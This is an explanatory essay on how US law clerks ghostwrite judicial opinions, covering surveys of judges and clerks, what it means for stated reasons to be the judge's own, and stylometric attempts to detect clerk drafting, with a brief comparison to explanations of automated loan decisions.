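# Judicial opinions ghostwritten by law clerks, and explanations given by someone other than the decider

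## How judicial opinions get written, and what it means to ask whose reasons they state

A judicial opinion is the document in which a court announces its decision in a case and gives its reasons. In the United States, an opinion usually carries one judge's name, but a law clerk often ghostwrites most of it. Clerks are lawyers, usually young, who research and draft for a judge for a year or two. Readers take an opinion to give the reasons that led the judge to her vote, but the clerk who drafts it may not know what those reasons were.

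### From the briefs to the signature

The process is easiest to follow in a federal court of appeals, where most cases go to a panel of three judges. The party who lost in the trial court, called the appellant, files a brief arguing that the court made an error. The other side files a brief in response, and the appellant may reply. The judges hear no witnesses and work from the record of the trial court proceedings.

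Before the lawyers argue, many judges have a clerk write a bench memo, a short document to use at the hearing. The *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, describes it as mostly a summary of the briefs, often only a page or two long, with a list of points to clear up at argument. Some judges also want the clerk's view of who should win, while others want no views, or none until after the argument. In some circuits (the regions of the federal appeals courts), one clerk's memo goes to all three judges, so that clerk's framing of the case can reach the whole panel before anyone votes.

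Oral argument follows, unless the court decides to skip it. The judges then meet, in most courts right after the day's arguments, and usually reach a tentative decision. The presiding judge assigns the opinion to one member of the panel.

The work then moves to that judge's chambers, her office of clerks and other staff. The Federal Judicial Center divides the writing of an opinion into five steps: learning the arguments, researching, planning, outlining and writing. During the first step, before drafting anything, the clerk discusses the structure, rationale and result with the judge. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2018), a writing guide for new clerks, describes repeated exchanges after that. The clerk might prepare an outline for the judge's comments, then a draft for further comments, and a fellow clerk might review the result. According to the Federal Judicial Center, most judges also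 prefer their clerks to write in the judge's own style, and it suggests that clerks read several of the judge's earlier opinions to learn it. A clerk who imitates the style well removes the most obvious sign that someone else wrote the opinion.

Once the judge is satisfied, the draft goes to the other two members of the panel for approval. They may suggest changes, and a judge who disagrees strongly enough may write a dissent. Some courts also circulate the draft to every active judge, with a time limit for suggestions. Then the judge sends the final text to the clerk of court, an administrative officer, not a law clerk, and the court releases it to the public.

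The Federal Judicial Center tells law clerks not to comment on an opinion or try to explain it after its release. Outsiders therefore get only the published account of the reasons, and the clerk, who may know most about how it took shape, cannot add to it.

### What an opinion is for

The parties are an opinion's most immediate readers. The Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Writing Manual* (2013) begins its list of an opinion's functions with communicating the court's conclusions and reasons to the parties and their lawyers. The losing party needs this more. Even when a lawyer has padded a brief with hopeless points, the manual says the opinion should mention them and call them meritless, so that the lawyer knows the court noticed them.

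Courts also use published opinions to announce the law to people outside the case. When an appeal court publishes a precedential opinion, later panels and the trial courts below must follow the rule on which the decision rests. The legal reason for a decision can therefore matter to far more people than its outcome, which mainly concerns the two sides. Courts have too many appeals to write such an opinion for each, so they decide many with short memoranda or summary orders, particularly where the law is settled and only the facts are new.

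Written reasons also make review possible, because a higher court needs to see how a judge reached her decision to tell whether she went wrong. The Federal Judicial Center describes a practice in trials without a jury, where the judge may set out findings of fact and conclusions of law in separately numbered paragraphs. One argument for this practice is that an appeal court can then check them one by one.

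Writing an opinion also benefits the writer by testing her reasoning. In the 1991 edition of its writing manual, the Federal Judicial Center told judges that "in the writing lies the test of the thinking that underlies it". A position that seemed solid in discussion sometimes cannot be justified in writing. A clerk can inform the parties, state a rule and leave a record for review about as well as a judge can. But when the clerk writes the opinion, the clerk is the one who discovers that the argument does not work, and the judge learns of it only if the clerk tells her or she reads the draft closely enough to notice.

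### How the clerk's job grew

Horace Gray began the practice of hiring law clerks. As chief justice of the Massachusetts high court, and then as a Justice of the US Supreme Court from 1882 to 1902, he paid an assistant with his own money and called him his secretary, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Court Officers and Staff*. He chose bright young graduates of Harvard Law School, which he had also attended, including Louis Brandeis, who later became a Justice. Gray's successor, Oliver Wendell Holmes, continued the practice, and the Supreme Court Historical Society (2007) traces how it spread from there until Congress formalized it.

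Congress paid for a stenographer for each Supreme Court Justice in 1886 but did not fund legally trained assistants until 1919. It called them "law clerks" to distinguish them from the stenographers. Judges of the circuit courts of appeals got one clerk each in 1930, although some members of the Judicial Conference, the judges' own administrative body, doubted that the help was necessary. Trial judges could have clerks from 1936 if the senior judge of the circuit certified a need, with a limit of 35 clerks nationwide in the first year. Congress dropped the certification requirement in 1959. Caseloads and budgets grew over the next four decades, and the Federal Judicial Center reports that the number of clerks rose steadily with them. By 2011 each Supreme Court Justice could have four clerks.

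The clerks' work changed too. Early clerks looked up cases, checked citations and ran personal errands. SCOTUSblog's *Legal scholarship highlight*, a summary of a study by Jeffrey Rosenthal and Albert Yoon, gives the usual account, in which a Supreme Court clerk was a stenographer in the late nineteenth century, a legal assistant in the 1920s, and something like a law firm associate from the 1950s. The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court* describes how the political scientists Artemus Ward and David Weiden explain the last change. Until the 1950s, the Justices who wrote fastest were assigned the most opinions. Chief Justices Fred Vinson and Earl Warren thought the load should be equal, which left the slower writers with more than they could manage, so their clerks had to help. If Ward and Weiden are right, clerks at the Court came to draft opinions in large part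 because of a change in how opinions were assigned, without anyone deciding that clerks should draft them.

### Degrees of delegation

No statute lists a law clerk's duties. Clerks do what their judge tells them to, and the arrangements differ from one chambers to the next. In the essay *Law Clerks*, Dane (2020), a law professor who once clerked at the Supreme Court, describes a range from clerks who only research, advise and fill in footnotes to clerks who draft nearly everything for judges who change little. The evidence on how many judges use each arrangement is patchy.

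| What the judge does | What the clerk supplies |
|---|---|
| Writes the opinion | Research, citation checks, criticism, perhaps footnotes |
| Dictates an outline | The prose, and the detail of each step |
| Gives the outcome and the ground | The argument from that ground, the authorities, the answers to the losing side |
| Gives only the outcome | The ground as well as the argument |
| Signs with little reading | The whole published text |

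The biggest difference is between judges who tell the clerk the ground for the decision and those who say only which party wins. Todd Peppers, a historian of the clerkship whom Dane quotes, points out that a court can rule for the same party on a narrow point of jurisdiction or by applying an elaborate legal test, and that the clerk often chooses which. William Rehnquist, who as Chief Justice defended having clerks write first drafts, still thought a Justice had to keep control of "the explanation of the outcome" as well as the outcome, according to SCOTUSblog.

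The table combines how much the judge tells the clerk beforehand with how closely she reviews the draft, but these can vary separately. A judge might say one word to her clerk and then spend a week revising the draft line by line, or she might dictate a careful outline and sign the result with little review. Dane observes that in chambers where the draft goes back and forth many times, it becomes hard to say where the clerk's part ends and the judge's begins. A clerk's statement that "I drafted it" therefore doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

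### Three ways in which reasons can be a judge's

In one sense, a judge's reasons are the considerations that led her to the outcome. These are her operative reasons, while the stated reasons are the ones in the published explanation. An explanation is faithful to the degree that the two match. Whether they match is a question of fact, but it is hard to answer because the judge's own report of her thinking is often the main evidence, and she may be mistaken. One rough test is to ask whether she would have voted the same way without a given consideration. The test fails when she had two reasons that were each sufficient, because removing either one would not change her vote.

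Ghostwriting is only one reason an opinion may not match the judge's actual reasoning. Dane notes that an opinion may be a justification or a reconstruction of the judge's reasoning as much as the reasoning itself. Even a judge who writes every word herself can leave out reasons that swayed her and include others because they will persuade her colleagues.

A judge can also make reasons her own by adopting them, which means reviewing reasons another person wrote and taking responsibility for them. She does this at a particular time, which can be well after her vote. Adoption also comes in degrees. A judge who reads the cases the clerk cited and checks the quotations against the record has reviewed the reasons more fully than one who skims for tone. Judges adopt one another's reasons too. In an ordinary appeal, two of the three judges on the panel join an opinion written in another judge's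 chambers.

Finally, the reasons may be the court's, whatever any judge thought. Once a court issues an opinion, lawyers and later judges work from its words. Dane, building on an article by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, compares opinions to black boxes. Judges who interpret an old opinion do not look for early drafts, memos between chambers or the author's private intentions, so its legal meaning does not depend on which clerk wrote it.

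The judge's name still matters when clerks draft the opinion. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), on whether for-profit companies could claim religious exemptions under a federal statute, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent relied on Justice William Brennan's 1987 opinion in an earlier case. The majority replied that she had misread Brennan's view, and cited a 1961 dissent of his. That exchange makes sense only if both Brennan texts express one mind's reasoning. Dane, a former Brennan clerk, recalls that clerks usually drafted Brennan's opinions. He concludes that the name on an opinion refers partly to a formal author, a figure readers construct from everything published under that name, who is related to the living judge but not identical to her.

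Lawyers disagree about which of these senses should matter. It helps to see first how much they can differ in a single case.

### A contract case with three endings

Suppose a wholesaler promised to deliver goods "within 30 days" and delivered them on the twenty-ninth working day, about six weeks after the order. The buyer sued and won. On appeal, the wholesaler argues that in this trade "days" means working days. The judge who will write the opinion votes to affirm because she finds it clear that "days" means calendar days. She tells her clerk only "affirm." The clerk reads the trial transcript and finds no sign that the wholesaler's lawyer mentioned trade usage. Appeal courts ordinarily refuse to consider an argument that a party did not raise at trial, so the clerk drafts an opinion affirming on that ground.

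The buyer wins either way, but the two grounds have different effects. The wholesaler would learn from the judge's ground that he misread the contract, and from the clerk's that his lawyer made a mistake. The judge's ground would also give later courts a rule about what "days" means in contracts like this one, while the clerk's would leave the meaning open. A higher court would study the contract if the opinion gave the judge's ground, and the transcript if it gave the clerk's. The draft probably wouldn't mention the judge's view even in passing. The Federal Judicial Center warns clerks that when a procedural issue decides a case, discussion of the substantive issues may be gratuitous.

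In one version, the clerk's draft persuades the judge. She checks the transcript, sees that the clerk is right, and decides that the procedural point is the better ground. It was not her original reason, but her vote at the panel's meeting was tentative, and by the time the decision became final, the procedural point was one of her reasons for keeping to it. She still thinks the wording is clear, so she would have affirmed without the procedural point. The published explanation is therefore accurate but incomplete, because it omits her reason based on the wording.

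In another, she reads the draft and is not persuaded. The wholesaler's lawyer mentioned trade practice in his closing speech, and she suspects that this was enough to raise the point. But she thinks the outcome is right, her colleagues are content and other cases are waiting, so she signs. She has adopted the draft's reasons, because she reviewed them and answers for them, but they never persuaded her. How troubling this is depends on what she doubts. If she thinks the procedural ground is sound but weaker than her own, signing looks like ordinary compromise on a court with several members. If she thinks it is false, she has told the wholesaler something about his case that she does not believe.

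The judge might instead sign the opinion without reading it. Her signature makes her publicly responsible for its reasons, but she has not adopted them, and the opinion does not give her own reason. The other two judges may have adopted them if they read the draft carefully when it circulated. The clerk may have thought all along that the wholesaler deserved to win, since the Federal Judicial Center instructs clerks who disagree with their judge to carry out her instructions "with the utmost fidelity". A court can therefore issue reasons that led no one to the decision.

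The published text is word for word the same in all three endings. It binds later courts equally, and the wholesaler cannot tell which ending he got.

### Two machine counterparts

Someone or something other than the decider may also explain an automated decision. When a lender's scoring model turns down a loan, the model is the decider, as the judge is in a court case. The explanation may come from a second program that estimates which facts about the applicant drove the score, or from a refusal letter written by staff of the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to decide about people. A law clerk can ask the judge why she voted to affirm, but the lender's staff cannot ask a scoring model why it refused the loan. The model also does not review the letter before it goes out, so only the deployer can adopt the reasons in it.

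## What judges, clerks and court papers say about who drafts

Most of what outsiders know about who drafts judicial opinions comes from judges and their clerks. Some judges have described their chambers in print, researchers have surveyed judges and former clerks, and a few Justices left files that historians can now read. These sources consistently indicate that a clerk writes the first draft in most American federal chambers today. They provide much weaker evidence about where the reasons in that draft come from.

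### Judges on their own chambers

William Rehnquist published an early insider account in December 1957, in a U.S. News & World Report article called *Who Writes Decisions of the Supreme Court?* Then a lawyer in private practice, he had clerked for Justice Robert Jackson a few years before. He recalled that Jackson wrote most of his opinions himself but occasionally let a clerk draft one along lines that Jackson laid down. Rehnquist worried more about the memos in which clerks advise the Justices on which cases to hear. He thought the clerks were more liberal than the Court and that their politics could influence their advice. Lat, a legal journalist who had clerked for an appeals court judge, writes in the 2016 essay *How Should a Judge Be* that members of Congress raised the idea of Senate confirmation hearings for Supreme Court clerks in 1958 and again in 1973.

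Thirty years after the article, Rehnquist was Chief Justice and his own clerks wrote the first drafts of his opinions. In his book *The Supreme Court: How It Was, How It Is* (1987), he explained that he gave the clerk a summary of the Justices' discussion, the result, and his view of the reasoning the opinion should use. He then revised the draft, sometimes heavily and sometimes very little. By then critics were attacking the Justices for relying on clerks, so he had a motive to stress how much guidance he gave.

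In *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013), Richard Posner drew on his thirty years as a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago. He divided appellate judges into writers and managers, counted himself among the writers, and argued that more judges should be writers. A former clerk at a different appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, supports his account of his own habits. The clerk's blog post, *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence* (2018), reports from "personal knowledge" that Posner always wrote the first draft and then had his clerks question him on it and suggest edits. In the Eleventh Circuit chambers where the blogger worked, clerks wrote both the bench memos and the first drafts.

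Lat cites three other appeals judges who have said openly that their clerks draft opinions. Diane Sykes, who sat on the same court as Posner, has her clerks draft and then edits heavily. She says the caseload is too large for most judges to do otherwise. Beverly Martin of the Eleventh Circuit generally has a clerk do the first review of the trial record, the initial research and the first draft. She calculated that each active judge on her court took part in an average of 723 decisions on the merits in a recent year, or about two a day with no days off. Kermit Lipez of the First Circuit thinks he could manage without clerks, but that his opinions would be "much shorter, more conclusory".

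These statements are more believable than denials would be, because admitting that clerks draft opinions exposes a judge to criticism. But they come from the few judges who were willing to discuss the subject in public.

Drafting by clerks is also fairly recent in the appeals courts. A 1976 study reported that judges on the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, still wrote most of their own opinions. Four decades later, Posner and the law professor Mitu Gulati interviewed appeals judges, most of whom thought that way of working was outdated and that their caseloads no longer allowed it.

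### What the surveys of judges counted

The most detailed figures concern district judges, who run the federal trial courts. For *Inside Judicial Chambers*, Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins (2008) mailed a questionnaire in autumn 2006 to all of them, about 956 including those in semi-retirement, and received 311 replies. The form asked each judge to tick which of a list of duties their clerks performed. Almost all ticked the box for dispositive motions, which are requests that can end a case or part of it without a trial, although Peppers and colleagues had expected many judges not to delegate drafting.

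| Writing task given to clerks | Share of the 311 judges |
|---|---|
| Memoranda and orders on dispositive motions | 97% |
| Orders on other motions | 86% |
| Jury instructions | 72% |
| Orders on a magistrate judge's recommendations | 60% |
| Non-legal texts such as speeches | 14% |
| Sentencing notebooks or scripts | 12% |

The 97 percent is a share of the judges who replied. The 303 judges who said that their clerks draft these rulings are about 32 percent of all the judges who got the form. The true share could be anywhere from 32 percent, if every judge who didn't reply writes alone, to 99 percent, if none of them does. The low end is hard to believe, since it would mean that nearly all the judges who write alone didn't reply. But the survey was anonymous, so Peppers and colleagues could not tell which judges to send a second request. Low response is a common problem in research on judges.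 LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that when another team surveyed 502 federal judges in late 2025 about their use of AI, only 112 answered.

The tick-box format is a bigger limitation, because a judge whose clerks draft every order would tick the same box as a judge whose clerks draft one a year. Peppers and colleagues also did not ask whether the judge supplied an outline, the governing cases or even the outcome. They acknowledge this, and assume that many judges give specific instructions. Their 97 percent figure therefore shows only that nearly all the judges who replied have their clerks draft at least some orders.

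For *The Management of Staff by Federal Court of Appeals Judges*, Gulati and Posner (2016) interviewed 75 appeals judges, mostly by telephone, and sorted them into three types, which Lat summarises. An "editing" judge tells a clerk the outcome, gives some guidance and revises the clerk's draft. An "authoring" judge writes the draft and has a clerk check it, suggest changes and look into weak points. A "delegating" judge also edits clerks' drafts, but hands part of the management to a senior figure in chambers, often a career clerk who stays for years. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *New Working Paper Examines Staff Management by Federal Appellate Judges* reports that the editing type was the most common and that the interviews were anonymous.

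Anonymity probably made the judges less guarded about what the public would think, but the interviewers still knew who they were. One of the two interviewers was a colleague well known for believing that judges should write their own opinions, and a judge who hardly changed her clerks' drafts might not have wanted to tell him. The interviews also relied on the judges' own accounts, and comparing those accounts with successive drafts of real opinions would be a stronger test.

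A smaller set of interviews suggests that a judge's contribution can change within a single year. For *Designated Hitters, Pinch Hitters, and Bat Boys* (2019), Molloy, a district judge in Montana, interviewed 26 district and magistrate judges in confidence. All of them believed in what he calls the "August Effect", the errors and poor judgment that come with new clerks, who usually start in August. One judge said that short-term clerks were "not worth a hoot because they have no wisdom". Molloy concludes that a new clerk needs closer supervision than one in the second year. If judges act on this, they give more instruction and do more rewriting in the autumn than in the following summer. Molloy chose only judges who had switched between short-term and career clerks, so his sample cannot show how common any arrangement is. He thanks three of his own clerks for helping him turn a thesis into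 the article.

### Where the 95 percent comes from

Writers often repeat that about 95 percent of federal judges leave the drafting to clerks. In a post on Above the Law, the legal news site he founded, Lat put the share "as high as 95 percent, according to one study". In his law review essay, he dates the study to 2013 and gives the figure as 95 percent of the federal judges surveyed.

The figure very probably comes from *Surgeons or Scribes?* (Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins, 2014), a follow-up to the same researchers' district court survey. The essay's footnote for the figure reads only "Id. at 326". In legal citation, "id." refers to the work cited immediately before, but here that is a 1980 book, which cannot contain a 2013 survey. Three notes earlier, Lat cites *Surgeons or Scribes?*, which starts on page 313 of its volume, so page 326 would fall inside it.

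If so, the usual wording overstates the finding. Peppers and colleagues surveyed only judges of the federal courts of appeals for that article. The figure would describe those who replied, and it would be a share of judges, not of opinions. Suppose 95 out of 100 judges have clerks draft, but many of them keep the important cases for themselves. Clerks would then write the first drafts of fewer than 95 percent of the opinions, and perhaps a much smaller share of the ones lawyers cite. The result for district judges makes it plausible that nearly all federal judges use clerks as drafters to some degree, but neither survey supports the claim that clerks draft 95 percent of published opinions.

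### Former clerks and the Justices' files

The main survey on who drafts Supreme Court opinions comes from Ward and Weiden's book *Sorcerers' Apprentices* (2006). They collected anonymous questionnaires from 160 former clerks who had served over the previous fifty years, and also used interviews, earlier books and the papers of past Justices. According to The New York Sun, they concluded that of the Justices then sitting, only John Paul Stevens wrote all his own first drafts, while Antonin Scalia and David Souter regularly wrote some.

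Some former Supreme Court clerks said their drafts changed little. A clerk to Sandra Day O'Connor in the 1990s said that she never revised his drafts, and a clerk to William Brennan in the 1980s recalled only "little revisions". Each account is one person's recollection, and Ward and Weiden warn that former clerks may inflate their role. If O'Connor did leave the drafts unrevised, she may have paid little attention or given such full instructions that nothing needed changing. Ward and Weiden found that clerks generally worked from instructions, though some instructions were more detailed than others.

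USA Today similarly reported in 1998 that eight of the nine Justices routinely let clerks write first drafts, according to A-Mark Foundation's *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield?* (2022). The newspaper found that the ninth, Stevens, occasionally did so too, whereas Ward and Weiden reported that he wrote all of his first drafts. His practice may have changed between the two inquiries, or one set of informants, relying on memory, may have been wrong.

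The Justices' own papers can avoid some of these problems, because people wrote them at the time for use inside the Court. Researchers who compared the drafts of Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall, for example, found fewer traces of individual clerks' style in Powell's. The A-Mark Foundation links this difference to the stricter procedures in Powell's chambers. Powell once compared the Justices' chambers to "nine little law firms", which fits a system where a senior lawyer assigns work, has it checked, and approves it before it leaves the office.

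Harry Blackmun's papers caused the sharpest dispute. In *The Brains Behind Blackmun* (Legal Affairs, 2005), the historian David Garrow used them to argue that Blackmun had given his clerks far more control over his work than other modern Justices whose papers were open had given theirs. Critics of delegation still cite the article. In a memo to Blackmun during a major abortion case in 1992, his clerk Stephanie Dangel wrote that "the people of America need someone to tell them the truth". Ward and Weiden cite clerks' memos from that case as examples of explicitly political advice.

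The memo proves that a clerk felt free to give Blackmun such advice, but not that he needed it. He had written the Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* almost twenty years earlier and hardly depended on a young lawyer for his views on abortion. The papers also preserve only what people wrote down. A clerk's long memo survives, while a ten-minute conversation in which the Justice told her what to write leaves no trace. Chambers where people talked a great deal and wrote little will therefore look more clerk-driven in the archive than they were. A clerk's spoken advice could be missing too, so the papers are better evidence of who produced the text than of who first thought of the argument.

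### Courts that make drafting part of the job

In some European courts, staff are publicly known to draft judgments. Article 24 of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court Act gives the court's legally trained clerks an advisory voice in decisions and the task of drafting its judgments. The published judgment names the clerk along with the judges. *In the Shadow of the Judge* (2017), Nina Holvast's study of judicial assistants in Dutch district courts, describes how they prepare cases, attend hearings and often draft the judgment.

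A losing party in Switzerland knows who probably wrote the text, which the wholesaler in the contract case could not find out. Disclosing the drafter removes the ghostwriting, but the party still does not know whether the clerk was recording the judges' reasons or finding reasons for a result they had already chosen.

### Why insiders are poor witnesses

American clerks work under strong pressure to stay silent. The A-Mark Foundation reports that the Supreme Court's code of conduct requires clerks there to give the Justices and the Court "complete confidentiality, accuracy, and loyalty", and that most keep quiet long after they leave. In the district court survey, 88 percent of judges said they formally discuss confidentiality with new clerks, and most of those judges told clerks that whatever happens in chambers stays there. About one judge in five had fired a clerk, but only about 5 percent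 of the firings were for breaking confidence.

Practising lawyers share this reluctance. The former Eleventh Circuit clerk who vouched for Posner spent fifteen years in an Inn of Court, a club where judges and lawyers meet to discuss their profession. The members debated many controversial topics, including whether judges' personal values drive their decisions. But they never agreed to hold a session on law clerks, a topic they considered "just too hot", according to *Law Clerks, Judicial Power, and the Code of Silence*.

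Clerks' affection for their judges also distorts the record. Peppers and colleagues reviewed the literature on district court clerks and found mostly tributes by former clerks to retired or dead judges. A clerk who writes a tribute is unlikely to mention that the judge signed drafts without reading them. Clerks who fell out with their judges may have the opposite motive, but they have careers to protect and seldom publish.

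Former clerks may flatter themselves by exaggerating how much of an opinion they wrote, and judges may do so by exaggerating how closely they supervised. In the district court survey, 81 percent of judges said that district judges were not too dependent on their clerks, but they were much less willing to say whether appeals judges were. The judges were assessing their own group, so the 81 percent figure is weak evidence about supervision.

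Despite their opposing biases, judges and clerks both report that clerks usually write first drafts, and judges report it although it might embarrass them. Their agreement makes the claim about as secure as it can be for confidential work. The same reasoning doesn't help establish how much judges instruct clerks and revise their drafts, because judges have a motive to overstate their part and clerks to understate it.

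### The first draft and the reasons in it

Knowing who wrote every first draft would not show who supplied the reasons, because judges vary in how much they tell the clerk beforehand. A clerk who is told only the outcome may take the argument from the brief written by the winning side's lawyer, or may find a ground that nobody in the case had argued.

Lat's *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks* recounts an episode from law professor Josh Blackman's time as a clerk. In a complicated commercial case, Blackman recommended that the judge resolve a new legal question on a motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a case without a trial, and the opinion did so. The losing side's lawyers then pointed out that the other side had waived the issue, meaning it had lost the right to rely on it. The judge had Blackman remove the discussion from the opinion. Blackman had clearly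 supplied one of the stated reasons, and the judge had adopted it without noticing the flaw. The public learned of this only because Blackman chose to tell the story. His account leaves open whether that reason had affected the judge's decision or only appeared in the text.

The blog post *Law Clerks and Jurisprudence* (2020) tells a story about Thurgood Marshall that is harder to interpret, and warns that the memory may be inaccurate. Until 1971 Marshall held that every new constitutional ruling on criminal procedure should apply to all past cases. In the Court's 1970–71 term he had a clerk who preferred Justice John Marshall Harlan's view, that new rulings should apply to cases still on direct appeal but generally not to prisoners whose appeals were over. Marshall's opinion in *Williams v. United States* then took Harlan's approach.

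If the story is right, the clerk brought the new position into chambers. But Marshall may have listened to the argument, decided he had been wrong, and asked for an opinion explaining his new view. In that case the reasons were his by the time he signed, as they could have been if he had learned them from a good brief. Or he may have cared mainly about the result in *Williams* and let the clerk choose the theory. A record showing that the clerk wrote every word of the first draft would fit either account.

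Clerks can also add reasons to an opinion without changing the judge's own. Lat quotes Lipez's view that clerks make opinions more candid by letting judges explore the law and the record more fully. If Lipez would have written a much shorter opinion alone, some of the reasons in the longer one are there because a clerk had time to develop them. Lipez may agree with all of them, but he could have decided the case before a clerk developed some of them.

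Even when a judge writes the first draft, some of the reasons may come from clerks. Posner's clerks questioned him about what he had written, so an argument in an opinion he wrote entirely himself could still have come from a clerk's objection to an earlier draft. A judge who writes may also ask a clerk to research a weak point and then revise the opinion based on what the clerk finds.

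## What writing style shows about who wrote an opinion

Judges and clerks can keep quiet about who drafted an opinion, but its text is public. If several people wrote the opinions issued under one judge's name, their wording may differ enough for a computer to detect. Researchers have tested this with stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. They can tell one judge's chambers from another's fairly well, but they have much weaker evidence about how much of each chambers' writing the clerks do.

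### Why researchers count words like "the" and "of"

Researchers who want to learn about an opinion's author often count function words, such as "the", "of" and "which". Every writer needs these words on every subject, and few people think about how often they use them. Someone who often uses "with" in a recipe should also use it often in an article about oil prices. A word like "stallion" shows what the case was about, since any author would use it in an opinion about the sale of a racehorse.

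The best-known use of the method concerns the Federalist Papers, essays from the 1780s in favour of the US Constitution. Either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison could have written some of the unsigned essays. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared word frequencies and concluded that Madison probably wrote them.

Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, counted 63 function words in majority opinions from 1991 to 2009. They took the words from Mosteller and Wallace's list of 70, dropping seven, including "upon" and "shall", that made up less than one word in a thousand in Supreme Court opinions. The Justices differed noticeably in how often they used these words. Anthony Kennedy's opinions used "now" more than twice as often as Antonin Scalia's, and "such" less than half as often.

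These differences were large enough to identify whose name was on an opinion. For each opinion by a pair of Justices, Rosenthal and Yoon trained a program on the pair's other opinions and had it guess which of the two had issued that one. Between Kennedy and Scalia, it was right for 135 of Kennedy's 147 opinions and 135 of Scalia's 156. Some pairs were harder to tell apart, and the program did only a little better than chance on Rehnquist and Clarence Thomas. A few constitutional scholars whom Rosenthal and Yoon consulted said they could not identify the Justice from style alone.

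A recognisable style doesn't show that the judge wrote the opinion, because clerks often imitate their judge. A chambers could keep the same style for years while different people did the drafting. Rosenthal and Yoon therefore also measured how much the style varied among a single Justice's opinions. They reasoned that a Justice who wrote alone would be more consistent than a series of clerks.

### From word counts to a variability score

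Their measure compares each word's actual count in an opinion with its expected count, which is the number of times it would appear if the judge used it at the same rate in every opinion. If "of" makes up 6 percent of the words in her opinions, a 1,000-word opinion should contain it about 60 times. The program squares the difference between the two counts and divides the result by the expected count. Squaring gives big differences more weight and stops a surplus in one opinion from cancelling a shortage in another.

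Suppose a judge has written three opinions of 1,000 words each, and they contain "of" 60, 62 and 58 times. The expected count for each is the average, 60. The differences are 0, 2 and 2, so the squared differences divided by 60 add up to 0.13. If the counts were 40, 75 and 65, the average would still be 60, but the differences would be 20, 15 and 5, and the sum would be 10.8. Even if the judge's habits never changed, chance would produce a sum of about 2 on average for one word in three opinions. By this measure, the first set of counts varies less than chance would predict, while the second varies about five times as much as chance would predict.

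The program adds up these sums for all 63 words, plus one more category for every other word in the text. The total is called a chi-squared statistic, written χ². If K is the number of opinions, the variability score is

V = χ² / (63 × (K − 1))

The denominator is the average χ² that chance alone would produce, so a judge whose writing habits never changed would have a V of about 1. Rosenthal and Yoon checked this with documents made of randomly chosen words, which scored 1.005 on average. For Scalia's 156 opinions, χ² was about 30,564 and the value expected by chance was 9,765, giving a V of 3.13.

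No Justice scores near 1, because people don't write by drawing words at random. A score above 1 is therefore not evidence that a judge had help. The scores are useful for comparing judges, but a gap between two judges might only reflect which cases they happened to write. To check this, Rosenthal and Yoon drew 100 of a Justice's opinions at random, allowing repeats, and calculated V for that sample. They did this 1,000 times for each Justice and compared every result for one Justice with every result for the other. Kennedy's score was higher than Scalia's in more than 99.99 percent of the pairs. Kennedy's opinions do vary more than Scalia's in their use of these words, but the test does not show why.

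### Comparing the scores with reputations

In *Judicial Ghostwriting* (2011), Rosenthal and Yoon extended the analysis to the Court's whole history. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who gave his clerks little legal work, had the lowest score of any Justice at 1.78. William Douglas, who said he wrote all his own opinions, scored 2.53. Sandra Day O'Connor (3.85), Kennedy (3.73), Byron White (3.71) and Harry Blackmun (3.70) had the highest scores. Scores for the Court as a whole rose steadily after 1950, as clerks became drafters. Rosenthal and Yoon concluded that the Justices were relying more and more on clerks to write their opinions.

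They also scored Posner and his colleague Frank Easterbrook, another appeals judge with a reputation for writing his own opinions. Posner scored 2.60 and Easterbrook 2.42, both lower than any Justice then on the Court.

Other scores do not fit the theory. Thurgood Marshall was known for delegating, but his score of 3.33 was close to those of several colleagues. Rosenthal and Yoon repeat a story that when someone pointed out a conflict with one of his earlier opinions, he replied that it was a former clerk's opinion, not his. John Paul Stevens was known for drafting his own opinions, but those from 1991 to 2009 varied significantly more than Scalia's. Rosenthal and Yoon suggest that Stevens may have relied on clerks more than people believed. That is possible, but if scores that match a justice's reputation count as support for the measure, then scores like these should count against it.

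Rehnquist is a more serious problem because his clerks drafted for him, yet he scored 3.01, slightly lower than Scalia. In their statistical paper, Rosenthal and Yoon treated him as a Justice who apparently wrote his own opinions. They combined his opinions with Scalia's and Stephen Breyer's to see whether adding authors would raise the score. It rose only to 3.46, from between 3.13 and 3.31 for each Justice separately. But by Rehnquist's own account, many people had already worked on his share of the sample. A Justice can therefore delegate nearly all the first drafts and still get a low score.

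Rosenthal and Yoon also tried the score on famous books, which they mostly cut into pieces of 2,000 words. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* scored 1.80 and *The Communist Manifesto* scored 1.81, while the two combined scored 2.41. Nearly all the other combinations of books also scored higher than either book alone, so mixing authors tends to raise V. But the *Manifesto* has two authors, and it scored about the same as Mill's book. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* scored 2.68, higher than Posner's opinions, and adding other novels to it sometimes lowered the score. Some people's style varies more than others', so a judge who writes every word could still score high.

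In *Judicial Ghostwriting*, Rosenthal and Yoon also measured how much each judge's score varied from year to year, since a new group of clerks should bring a new mix of styles. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, was 0.71 for O'Connor and 0.62 for Kennedy, but only 0.14 for Posner and 0.18 for Easterbrook. Much of this difference may come from how many opinions each judge issued. O'Connor issued about 11 majority opinions a year and Posner about 80. A score based on 11 opinions will vary more than one based on 80, even if the judge's habits stay the same.

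### Longer opinions get higher scores

Rosenthal and Yoon chose V partly because they wanted a score that did not depend on the length of the opinions. V is independent of length only if a judge's habits are constant and all the variation comes from chance, which their own results rule out. When a judge's habits vary, longer opinions raise the score.

A judge might use "of" for 5 percent of the words in one opinion and 7 percent in another. If each opinion has 1,000 words, the counts are 50 and 70, the expected count is 60, and the sum is 3.3. If each has 4,000 words, the counts are 200 and 280, the expected count is 240, and the sum is 13.3. The second sum is four times as large because the opinions are four times as long. Her habits vary by the same amount in both cases, and chance would still contribute only about 1.

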